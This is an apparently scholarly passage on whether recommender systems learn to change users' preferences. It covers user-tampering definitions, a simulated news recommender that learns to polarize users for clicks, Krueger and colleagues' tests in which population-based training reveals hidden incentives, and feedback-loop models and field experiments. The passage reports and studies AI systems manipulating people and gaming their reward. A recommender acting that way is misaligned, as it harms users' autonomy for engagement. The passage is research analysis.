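By the test of Everitt and colleagues, the recommender can have an instrumental control incentive over the user's interests. (They proved the result for diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.)

Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to change a user's interests only if each step is one recommendation, because the change then affects only later rewards. If a step is a session of twenty videos and the reward is total viewing time, the early videos can change how the user responds to the later ones, so the incentive remains even at γ = 0.

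### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's changing of a user's opinions or interests as a means to more engagement later. They give two definitions:

- **Learnable tampering:** the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. This means that it can influence those interests and that doing so would raise its expected reward.
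- **Exploited tampering:** in at least one state, the recommender's learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests.

Even when a recommender could learn to tamper, it may not have done so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that a system may not act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because its training has settled on a policy that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. They add that it is often unclear which variables belong in the diagram, since a person's beliefs are hard to separate from their preferences.

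Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences," "opinions," "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which affects what counts as tampering. If a video service introduces someone to a new channel because she will probably watch the rest of its videos, zdgroff would call this giving her information rather than changing her preferences, but it could meet both definitions of tampering. A recommender that avoided repetitive videos so as not to spoil someone's interest in a subject would also meet the definition of exploiting tampering. The definitions cover influence that increases engagement, but someone still has to decide whether that influence is harmful.

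Exploited tampering is also hard to detect on a live platform. In a simulation, engineers can retrain the recommender with users' interests held fixed, but they can't stop real people's interests from changing in response to what they read.

### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

In reward tampering, an agent changes how its own reward is calculated. Suppose a household robot learns from its owner how tidy the kitchen should be. The robot could score better by getting the owner to give easier instructions, even though the owner still wanted the same standard of tidiness. A recommender that changes its users can look like it is tampering with its reward, because their clicks determine whether it gets one.

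Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that reward tampering has a different causal structure from a recommender changing its user. In reward tampering, the agent corrupts its own estimate of a true standard that its actions can't alter. A recommender's reward rule is explicit and stays the same, for instance one point per click, but the recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment. This changes the user's actual interests, so there is no fixed standard to return to.

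Three of the known remedies for reward tampering work only if the hidden truth at one step has no effect on the recorded state at the next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because its state consists largely of people's responses, which depend on their hidden interests. Without those responses, the recommender could not learn which items worked.

A fourth remedy does not need this condition. Designers first build a model of the user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for their example, since the recommender would then get no reward for changing the real user's opinions. Later work on path-specific objectives develops the idea. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If someone becomes interested in politics through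 friends, a recommender tied to an old model would keep showing them very little politics. To avoid this, designers would have to separate these changes from those the recommender caused.

### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news feed to test whether a learner would exploit tampering. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click. With γ = 0.999, a click on the last recommendation is worth about 97% as much as a click on the first, so the learner is in effect maximizing total clicks.

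Each user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source:

| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, when a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the probability that she will click on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody ended up clicking on everything from their own side.

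Instead of these probabilities, the recommender's state contains only six counts: how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value, Q, of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every recommendation. If a left-wing user clicks more after seeing right-wing posts, those clicks raise the estimated value of the states in which they occur. Over many episodes, the updates also raise the estimated value of the right-wing recommendations that led to those states.

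Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the learner on users drawn at random from the five types, then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type. For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's responses revealed which type of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but made the user more responsive to left-wing ones.
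3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts to the now more polarized user.

It did the reverse for right-wing users. Four further types of user, none of which had appeared in training, received the same three-phase treatment.

The centrist was the exception because the polarizing rule applied only to left-wing and right-wing users. Opposing posts could not make a centrist click more, so the recommender matched the user's initial tastes. This suggests that the recommender had learned the rule's effect, because showing opposing posts by mistake or pushing everyone in one direction would probably have affected the centrist too.

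#### The reward from tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two simpler recommenders. One chose a source at random each time. Before any polarization, the strong-left user would click on 20% of its recommendations, or 6 out of 30. The other, a crude version of a sensible policy, chose at random for the first third of the episode and then always used the source with the best results so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe its total reward as similar to the learned policy's.

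They see this as a reason for more concern, because the learner repeatedly converged on tampering even though a safer policy would have earned nearly as much. But it also suggests that a platform would lose little by ruling out tampering. The comparison is imperfect because ten random recommendations include about three opposing posts on average, so some of the safer policy's reward would have come from accidental polarization.

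How much tampering pays depends on the strength of the polarizing effect. Suppose the recommender already knows that it is dealing with the strong-left user, and that each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fixed factor. If it shows k right-wing posts and then 30 − k left-wing ones, the expected number of clicks is

0.1k + (30 − k) × 0.4 × factor^k

with the click probability capped at 0.75. Showing only left-wing posts gives 12 clicks.

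| Effect of each right-wing post | Best number of right-wing posts | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 0 | 12.0 |
| +5% | 12 | 14.1 |
| +10% | 7 | 18.0 |

On these assumptions, tampering pays only if each opposing post raises later clicks by more than about 2.6%.

### What the simulation assumes

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation, which they acknowledge is greatly simplified. They also assumed that users click on more of their own side's posts as their views get stronger. The result shows that a learner can find and use a way of changing people that increases its reward if one exists, but not that one exists in real life. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) likewise makes the general point that the results of recommender simulations depend heavily on how researchers model the users.

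The simulated users also can't leave. A real person who opened a news app and saw seven posts in a row from the other political side might close it. Suppose that, in the example with a 5% effect, each right-wing post also carries a 2% chance that the user quits for the rest of the episode. This small risk removes nearly all the benefit of tampering, because the recommender can then get at most about 12.1 clicks, compared with 12 without tampering.

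The learner was also much simpler than a commercial recommender. It stored a separate value for every state and action, which was feasible because the six counts can take only about 1.9 million combinations. A platform with billions of items has to use neural networks that generalize from one state to another. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler method because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. Their choice suits a test of whether tampering is the better strategy, although the proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the past, and in this simulation the users' interests are hidden. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for a replication with deep Q-learning, the neural-network version.

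For the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built a follow-up simulation with a continuous range of political beliefs and deliberately rewarded the recommender for pushing people's beliefs in a chosen direction. Sparr explicitly does not claim that such manipulation is happening or is even possible with current methods. The thesis also concerns a platform that aims to change people's views, whereas Russell's argument is about platforms that only seek clicks.

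### Whether the signal is strong enough to learn from

zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people, but doubts that existing ones do. Changing someone's behavior is hard, so any later gain might disappear in the noise or be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

A simple calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose showing post A instead of post B raises the user's chance of clicking on each of the next 100 posts from 30% to 30.01%. The total gain is a hundredth of a click, but the number of clicks on 100 posts has a standard deviation of about 4.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, a platform would need about 3.3 million random showings of each post. If A instead raised the chance of an immediate click from 30% to 31%, the gain would be the same size, but about 33,000 showings of each would be enough.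 Later gains are harder to detect because other events in the meantime add noise.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google (2019) note in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* that people's satisfaction with a service can change over months, and that a policy's influence can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. The long-run effect of any single recommendation is often tiny compared with differences in immediate reward.

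In one model, a service can recommend "Choc," which is immediately appealing, or "Kale," which is less appealing but makes the user more satisfied over time. Average engagement is 8 times the user's satisfaction for Choc and 2 times for Kale, with satisfaction measured from 0 to 1. At any given level of satisfaction, Choc therefore produces four times as much immediate engagement. But with the experiment's settings, a user who gets only Choc ends up with satisfaction of about 0.08 and average engagement of 0.6, while a user who gets only Kale ends up with satisfaction of about 0.92 and average engagement of 1.8. The best policy offers Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc when it is high.

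When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the system's estimate of the user's satisfaction, Q-learning could barely distinguish the long-run values of Choc and Kale except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were extremely poor. The same kind of learner had found the tampering policy in the political simulation, where the effects appeared within 30 steps.

But they also found that they could strengthen the signal by making the system repeat each choice three or five times before it could switch. If Kale is worth slightly more than Choc each time, the difference adds up over the repetitions, so errors in estimating satisfaction are less likely to hide it. The system loses some flexibility, but not much if the user is changing slowly. With γ = 0.99, this nearly doubled performance in the best case. The aim was to help recommenders learn what keeps users satisfied,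 but the same method could make it easier to learn any slow change that increases the system's reward, including a harmful one.

Large platforms also have far more data than a simulation with one user at a time. A service with 500 million users could collect the 3.3 million showings in the earlier example very quickly if the two posts were common enough. Companies can also measure slow changes in real users. Google detected a gradual shift in how willing people were to click on ads, and Mladenov and colleagues cite a gradual rise in engagement after YouTube made its recommendations more varied. In both cases, though, researchers compared large groups that had been treated differently for a long time. To change one person's interests, a recommender would have to learn which of many possible sequences of recommendations works for that type of person, which divides the data into much smaller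 groups.

The objection may also weaken the case for long horizons. If later effects are too faint for a learner to detect that changing people's tastes increases its reward, they may also be too faint for it to detect that clickbait wears people out. It might still learn to avoid clickbait without learning to change tastes if the effects of clickbait are larger or appear sooner, but this would depend on the service and its users.

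Companies already use longer-horizon objectives. Besides the Kuaishou and YouTube systems described above, *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube deployed a system that turns predictions of short-term behavior into recommendation lists optimized for long-term user satisfaction. Such systems meet the horizon condition in Russell's argument, but their live results do not show whether the gains came from changing what people want.

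### Tampering without a plan

In an Alignment Forum discussion, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is skeptical of popular arguments about recommenders. He contrasts recommenders with the AI systems that worry him most, which would deliberately make plans in new situations. He considers it plausible that optimizing for engagement increases polarization, but gives such armchair theories little weight on questions this complicated. When a commenter pointed out that companies have good reason to spend billions on systems that keep people on their platforms, Shah replied that this incentive was reason to consider the hypothesis, but not enough to conclude that it was likely.

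Shah's point about evidence is fair, but tampering does not require a deliberate plan. The simulated news recommender had a table of values, and training raised the values of actions that led to more clicks. It did not represent polarization or its users' opinions. One reply to zdgroff similarly argues that if changing users is a good way to score well in training, it doesn't matter whether the resulting model "intends" to do it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal definition of intention that uses the same kind of path test as instrumental control incentives, so even a technical claim about intention need not imply human-like deliberation.

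Another commenter offers a simpler explanation for extreme political feeds. Extreme posts get immediate clicks, so a recommender shows them, and people who see them become more extreme. This would happen even if the recommender were not rewarded for changing people, so finding that a platform's users have become more extreme would not confirm Russell's account.

The same commenter suggests giving an algorithm a choice between a post that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to, but that polarizes those who click it. An engineer could train the same recommender once with γ = 0 and once with a high γ. If only the long-horizon version chose the polarizing post, and did so only when users' interests could change, the best explanation would be the later reward from changed users.

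## How short-horizon systems can still shift their users

Myopic training doesn't reward a recommender for changing its users, but users can still change in two ways. Engineers who choose among several such recommenders by their results over weeks or months may pick the ones that changed their users. A recommender may also keep showing people what they already like, and exposure may strengthen those tastes.

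### Two kinds of shift in the data

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" only for changes in the data that the learning system itself caused. A crash predictor trained on summer data will make mistakes on snowy roads, but the term doesn't cover that shift because the predictor didn't cause the snow. If the predictor warns drivers and they brake in time, it has caused a shift in its own data. That shift is welcome, because preventing crashes is the purpose of the warning.

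For a recommender, the shift can take two forms. Write x for the user and y for what the user clicks.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the mix of people who use the service.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), what a given kind of person clicks.

Suppose half of a news site's readers click on 60% of political stories and the other half click on 20%, for an overall rate of 40%. If enough of the less interested readers leave that they make up only a fifth of the audience, the rate rises to 52%. It also rises to 52% if everyone stays and each group's rate goes up by 12 percentage points. The overall click rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart, even though individual readers' click rates changed only in the second.

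*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* models the first kind of shift, with groups of users staying or leaving as services retrain. For the second kind, Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect. People who have seen a false news story once find it more believable afterward, and presumably more interesting.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses the term only for systems that alter their data "in pursuit of reward." The broader definition also covers changes that training does not reward.

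### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often call an incentive:

- An incentive is **present** if the behavior would improve the system's score.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance.
- The learner **pursues** it if it actually behaves that way.

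An incentive is hidden when it exists but training does not reveal it to the learner. For example, a model would score better on a test by memorizing the answers, but engineers routinely hide this incentive by keeping the test answers out of the training data. Similarly, myopic training hides a recommender's incentive to drive unpredictable users away, because the training signal leaves out how the recommender's choices affect which users come back.

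In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an instrumental control incentive, as described earlier, and hiding it. Designers could remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do to people or by heavily penalizing influence. If they only hide it, the system can still influence people, and a later change to the training method may reveal the incentive.

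It is hard to tell from a live system whether an incentive is hidden or the recommender is just too small or too poorly trained to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### The prediction test

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state s is 1 and zero when s is 0. The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

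Writing ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the predictions, the average squared error at each step is

(ŷ₁² + sσ²) + (ŷ₂² + 1)

The best prediction for both numbers at the present step is zero. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average error of 2. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its error on y₂ but makes its task easier by making y₁ perfectly predictable, so its average error is about 1.25.

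Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. After each step, it adjusts the predictions to reduce the error just recorded. The previous prediction has already fixed the state, so raising ŷ₂ can only increase the present error. On average, the adjustment moves ŷ₂ towards zero and doesn't account for the later reduction in error on y₁.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method engineers use to tune learning systems automatically. It trains several learners in parallel and, after every T steps, does the following:

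1. It measures each learner's performance.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including everything they have learned.
3. It randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

This selection process is an outer loop around the inner loop of each learner's own training. In the unit tests, it scored each learner on the last step of the interval. A learner that had been predicting above 0.5 for y₂ would by then have a y₁ that was easy to predict, so its total error would be lower than the others'. The outer loop would then copy the learner, including its high prediction. Gradient descent would keep pulling that prediction back towards zero, but repeated copying could restore it. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

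### Cooperating with one's future self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and its choice in the previous round.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner half a point more now, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return if γ, the weight on the next reward relative to the current one, is above 0.5.

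Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, which corresponds to showing the provocative item in the earlier worked example.

The basic learner uses REINFORCE, the method YouTube adapted for its recommender. A single number sets its probability of defecting, and it doesn't receive its previous choice as input. In either state, the average update makes defection more likely because defecting earns more immediately. These learners almost never cooperated.

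When population-based training selected among learners, those in large populations often cooperated. Cooperators had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so they scored 0 while habitual defectors scored −1/2, and the outer loop of the training copied the cooperators. This failure was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals between selections, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

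#### Why judging one round at a time can fail

Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1 and the outer loop compared learners on only one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that have all been cooperating and have no inner training. One starts defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected last time, while its copy earns 1/2. The outer loop then copies the second defector over the first. If the example continues by the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 in the next round, less than the cooperators' 0. The outer loop starts to replace them, and a few rounds later all five learners cooperate again.

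Cooperation survives here because a learner usually repeats its last choice. A learner that cooperated earlier is now in the good state it created, which makes cooperation look like the better choice. Krueger and colleagues therefore suggest that an outer loop can cause failure either by rewarding results over a longer period or by responding to this correlation between present behavior and the existing state.

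They tested the causes separately. To test the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over the last T rounds. This learner produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

For the second, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0. This learner estimates the average immediate reward of each choice. It chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the choice with the higher estimate. If its previous choice were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, regardless of its current choice, the averages would be 0 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation. But if it compared only defection after defection with cooperation after cooperation, the averages would be −1/2 and 0, and cooperation would look better. The learner tends to repeat its previous choice, which gives those two cases extra weight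 and can keep the estimates close enough to sustain cooperation.

Three of the five learners in the main experiment cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 that included these five, ten mostly cooperated. This failure to defect persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. They had given each learner an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after defecting, and set the initial state to "cooperated." Without this start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

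This result is therefore weak evidence about how often the problem occurs, but its mechanism matters for recommenders. At γ = 0, Q-learning predicts the immediate response to each choice, as a click model does. If a feed has made someone fond of a topic, a model whose input omits this history may attribute the resulting clicks to the topic itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner whose input included its previous choice would estimate all four rewards separately, and defection would have the higher immediate reward whatever the previous choice was.

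### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which type of article each user will click. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender chooses an article type for the top position, drawing it at random according to its predictions.
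3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests, and the recommender learns from the click.
4. The user type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that type of article rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales its interests so that gains in one reduce the others.

If the user's interest in the top article is 0.5, for example, loyalty rises by 0.015, which makes that user type about 1.5% more likely to appear relative to each other type. The fourth step therefore changes the mix of users, and the fifth changes their interests.

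The recommender's training rewards neither change, but both happen because the researchers built them into the simulation. They tested whether an outer loop, population-based training, would make the changes faster or larger. They trained 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the user population, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without the outer loop. Every ten steps, the loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate ones. It didn't tune any settings, so the runs with and without it differed only in this selection.

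With selection, accuracy improved faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type usually dominated the service. Some of the extra change might have come from learners becoming accurate sooner, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection produced less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They infer that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

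This reading is plausible, but accuracy and shift affect each other in this simulation. A recommender becomes more accurate when one predictable user type takes over, even if the takeover began by chance. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the user base changing faster than individual interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, and it can't show how strong the effect would be on a real platform.

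### Moving learners between environments

In the unit tests, learners that gave something up later received the benefit themselves, so selection favored them. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment, usually after every step. If learner A cooperates in one copy, learner B arrives next and collects the extra point. B then looks better than A, so selection no longer favors A's sacrifice.

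If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop compares the learners' results. This setup reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and it stopped Q-learning from cooperating most of the time. It worked less well with ten learners and selection after every step, when the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

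Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift that selection caused in the news simulation. The copies began with identical users but soon diverged, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder. The method assumes that the environments are interchangeable, which is a poor description of groups of people who have spent months with different feeds. (Researchers later reran the simulation to test a different remedy.)

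### What plays the outer loop in a company

A company that compares versions of a recommender and keeps those with the best later results has an outer loop, even if it doesn't use population-based training, because it selects among the versions in a similar way.

Retraining one model on new logs does not involve this kind of selection, because it fits the model to shifts that have already happened without searching for shifts that would improve later results. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) summarizes research on performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they predict. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that further retraining would leave unchanged, but a different model might have a lower error once its own effect on the data is included. In the prediction test, retraining settles on zero for both numbers, with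 an error of 2, even though a prediction just over 0.5 for y₂ would reduce the error to 1.25.

Launch decisions more closely resemble population-based training. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most are short, but platforms use them to estimate long-term business outcomes.

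A/B tests usually give each version its own users for the whole test, so a version that makes people easier to engage in the first week benefits in the second, just as a cooperator benefits from its previous choice. The length of the test therefore corresponds to T. Workshop participants reported that changes to social media ranking can take about a month to produce half of their eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, about 15% of it appears after a week and nearly 90% after three months. A longer test captures more of the harm from clickbait, but also more of the reward for changing users.

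A two-week test can also be part of a selection process with a much longer horizon, because companies can choose early measures and decision rules by the long-run results they produce. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses a long-term holdout to measure the value of fresh content, while a faster measure guides individual launches. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), by Netflix researchers, proposes judging a launch rule by the total effect it would have had on a long-run outcome, such as retention, across many past experiments.

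YouTube has automated part of this process. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe two agents based on Google's Gemini language models. The first proposes changes to a ranking model, including its training reward, and tests them on recorded data. The second decides which proposals deserve a live test and ranks them by how well it expects them to perform on the company's main long-run measures. Both agents use a shared record of earlier trials. The researchers write the problem as

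Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

Here Φ is the model's design, including its reward, θ*(Φ) is the model trained with that design, and M is the long-run measure. The inner model maximizes a reward built from what users do within a session. The outer process searches for the design whose trained model does best on M, subject to limits such as training cost. YouTube has launched several changes found this way. YouTube's inner model uses reinforcement learning and isn't myopic, but the outer process could also be applied to a myopic one.

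Other companies are building similar systems. According to *AutoLR* (2026), Kuaishou has one that proposes changes, writes the code, runs guarded A/B tests and learns from the results. *CORAL* (2026) describes a language model that continually adjusts recommenders on two large social platforms under human supervision. Automation lets a company try more versions, and in the unit tests, larger populations made failure more likely.

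#### How strong the selection is

Selection may be weaker in companies than in the unit tests. A launch usually changes how a recommender treats everyone, whereas manipulating people effectively might require different sequences for different users. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can test only a small fraction of the possible ranking weights, because measuring their effect on retention takes large, long experiments. Managers also consider costs and benefits that the main measures leave out, so they can reject a version that does well on those measures.

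Sigerson and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, in which launch decisions made at two weeks would have matched those made at two months 95% of the time. This doesn't rule out that the tests favored versions that change users, since some of that change may happen within the first two weeks.

When short and long tests disagree, relying on the long one may lead to better recommendations. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change. People may have found videos they liked more, or their tastes may have changed. Watch time alone can't show which happened, and a company that chooses changes based on watch time will keep this one either way.

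A company could imitate context swapping by randomly reassigning users to different versions each day, much as Google drew new groups of cookies in its ad study. No version would then benefit much from its own effect on users' habits. But the company would also miss slow improvements, such as the extra visits Facebook eventually gained by sending fewer notifications.

### Drift without any incentive

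A recommender system could still change its users even with every outer loop removed. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even myopic systems can cause systematic, undesirable changes in preferences. This requires only that the recommender respond to people's tastes and that those tastes respond to what people see.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model this with a number μ for a user's interest in each item. The probability of a click is

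1/(1 + e^(−μ))

so μ = 0 means a 50% chance. Each time the user sees the item, μ rises by a small amount δ if they click and falls by δ if they don't.

If δ = 0.01, a user with μ = 1 clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises μ by 0.0046 on average. At μ = −1, each showing lowers μ by the same amount on average. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to become strong ones. The researchers prove that interest will eventually grow or fall without bound if it keeps moving away from neutral at more than some minimum average rate and in steps of limited size. If δ is negative, a click reduces interest, as when someone tires of a song, and interest tends to return to neutral.

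Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with 100 items and different values of δ, usually with five recommenders that each showed five items at a time. They compared how fast the user's interests drifted from their starting point.

| Recommender | How it chooses items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Largest increase in interest per click | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Highest present interest, known exactly | Second |
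| Thompson sampling | Learns from clicks, with some random exploration | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Learns from clicks, favoring items it has rarely shown | Fourth |
| Random | Chance | Slowest |

The oracle that chooses items using only the user's current interests has no incentive to change them, yet it shifts them much faster than random recommendations do. The optimal oracle chooses the items that will change the user most, which also maximizes long-run clicks in this model. The difference in drift between the two oracles therefore roughly shows how much a long horizon adds to the drift that would happen anyway. Random recommendations also cause drift, because the model assumes that seeing an item can change the user's interest in it, regardless of how the system chose it.

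A little random exploration by the oracle sped up the drift, because it led the oracle to items whose appeal grew faster, but larger amounts slowed it. Steadily adding new items helped the systems that explored, by limiting how often the user saw any one item, but both oracles still caused drift. These results depend on the assumptions that interests can grow without limit and that items are independent, so liking one football clip doesn't affect interest in another.

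Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, use a more realistic recommender that describes users and items by shared features. It can therefore learn from one football clip that a user may like others. The system gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For items with a positive score, the true probability is somewhat higher:

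p + k(1 − p) × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how easily exposure strengthens the user's tastes. The last factor makes this effect fade once the user has a firm opinion. For items with negative scores, the true probability is lower than the prediction.

Suppose k is 0.5 and the system predicts a 60% chance of a like, when the true chance is 76%. If the system corrects its prediction to 76%, the true chance rises to 85%. Another correction raises it to 86%. Each correction strengthens the user's taste, even though the system is optimized only for accurate prediction. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, the process has only one resting point, where the system predicts 50% for everything, and that any small preference moves it away from there.

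This result follows largely from the model's definition of the user, whose taste always moves past the system's prediction, even if the prediction was too high to begin with. A real person might dislike the recommendation and correct the mistake. The model shows precisely how accurate, myopic learning could amplify preferences, but it isn't evidence that real users respond this way.

In simulations, the system also recommended more "problematic" items over time to users inclined to like them, even when only 0.1% of items were problematic. Ordinary items that resembled what those users liked led the system to the rarer ones. Updating the system's model of the user more slowly kept recommendations more varied.

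Kalimeris and colleagues then tested a simpler remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up an average of more than 25% of recommendations over a week. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for one group of about 37,000 and left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The recommender had apparently been showing these people more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. But the test didn't measure their underlying tastes, so it can't show whether the earlier recommendations had strengthened their interest in these videos or the recommender had misjudged that interest.

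## What experiments on real platforms show about changed preferences

The models of drift and tampering assume that recommendations change what people want. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups of people different recommendations and comparing the groups afterward. Most of these experiments measured people's political attitudes or what they chose to play, which are not quite the same as their tastes.

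Suppose a service replaces half of someone's cooking videos with football, and she starts watching more football. Her tastes may not have changed, since she can click only on what she sees. To find out, the service would have to offer her and someone whose feed had stayed the same an identical choice of videos, then compare what they pick. Even if her tastes did change, her opinions might not, since she could come to enjoy angry videos about gun control without changing her mind about it.

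### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in which Spotify tested how personalization affects the variety of what people listen to. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app showed a shelf of ten suggested podcasts to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. For about half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographics. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

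The personalized group played 28.9% more podcasts per user, entirely because more people tried one. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues calculated the Shannon entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories. If s_c is the share of a person's plays in category c, the entropy is

H = −Σ s_c ln s_c

The entropy of a listener's plays across categories is 0 for someone who plays only one category and 0.69 for someone who splits their plays evenly between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group, which is about the drop from an even split to a 70/30 split. Listeners in the personalized group also had less in common with one another.

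Personalization had brought in extra listeners, so the listeners in the two groups were not strictly comparable. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and found almost the same drop, 11.3%. Their method of counting categories is a bigger problem. They divided each play of a podcast with four category tags equally among the four, so a person who plays only one such show has an entropy of 1.39, twice that of someone who alternates equally between two shows with different single tags. Some of the drop may have occurred only because the personalized podcasts had fewer tags.

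The personalized group also played 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment did not change, such as search, and this listening was 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect people's preferences. But both differences could also arise if people found a show on the shelf and later opened the next episode from their library. When the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. If the personalized shelf did change people's tastes, the change was mostly short-lived.

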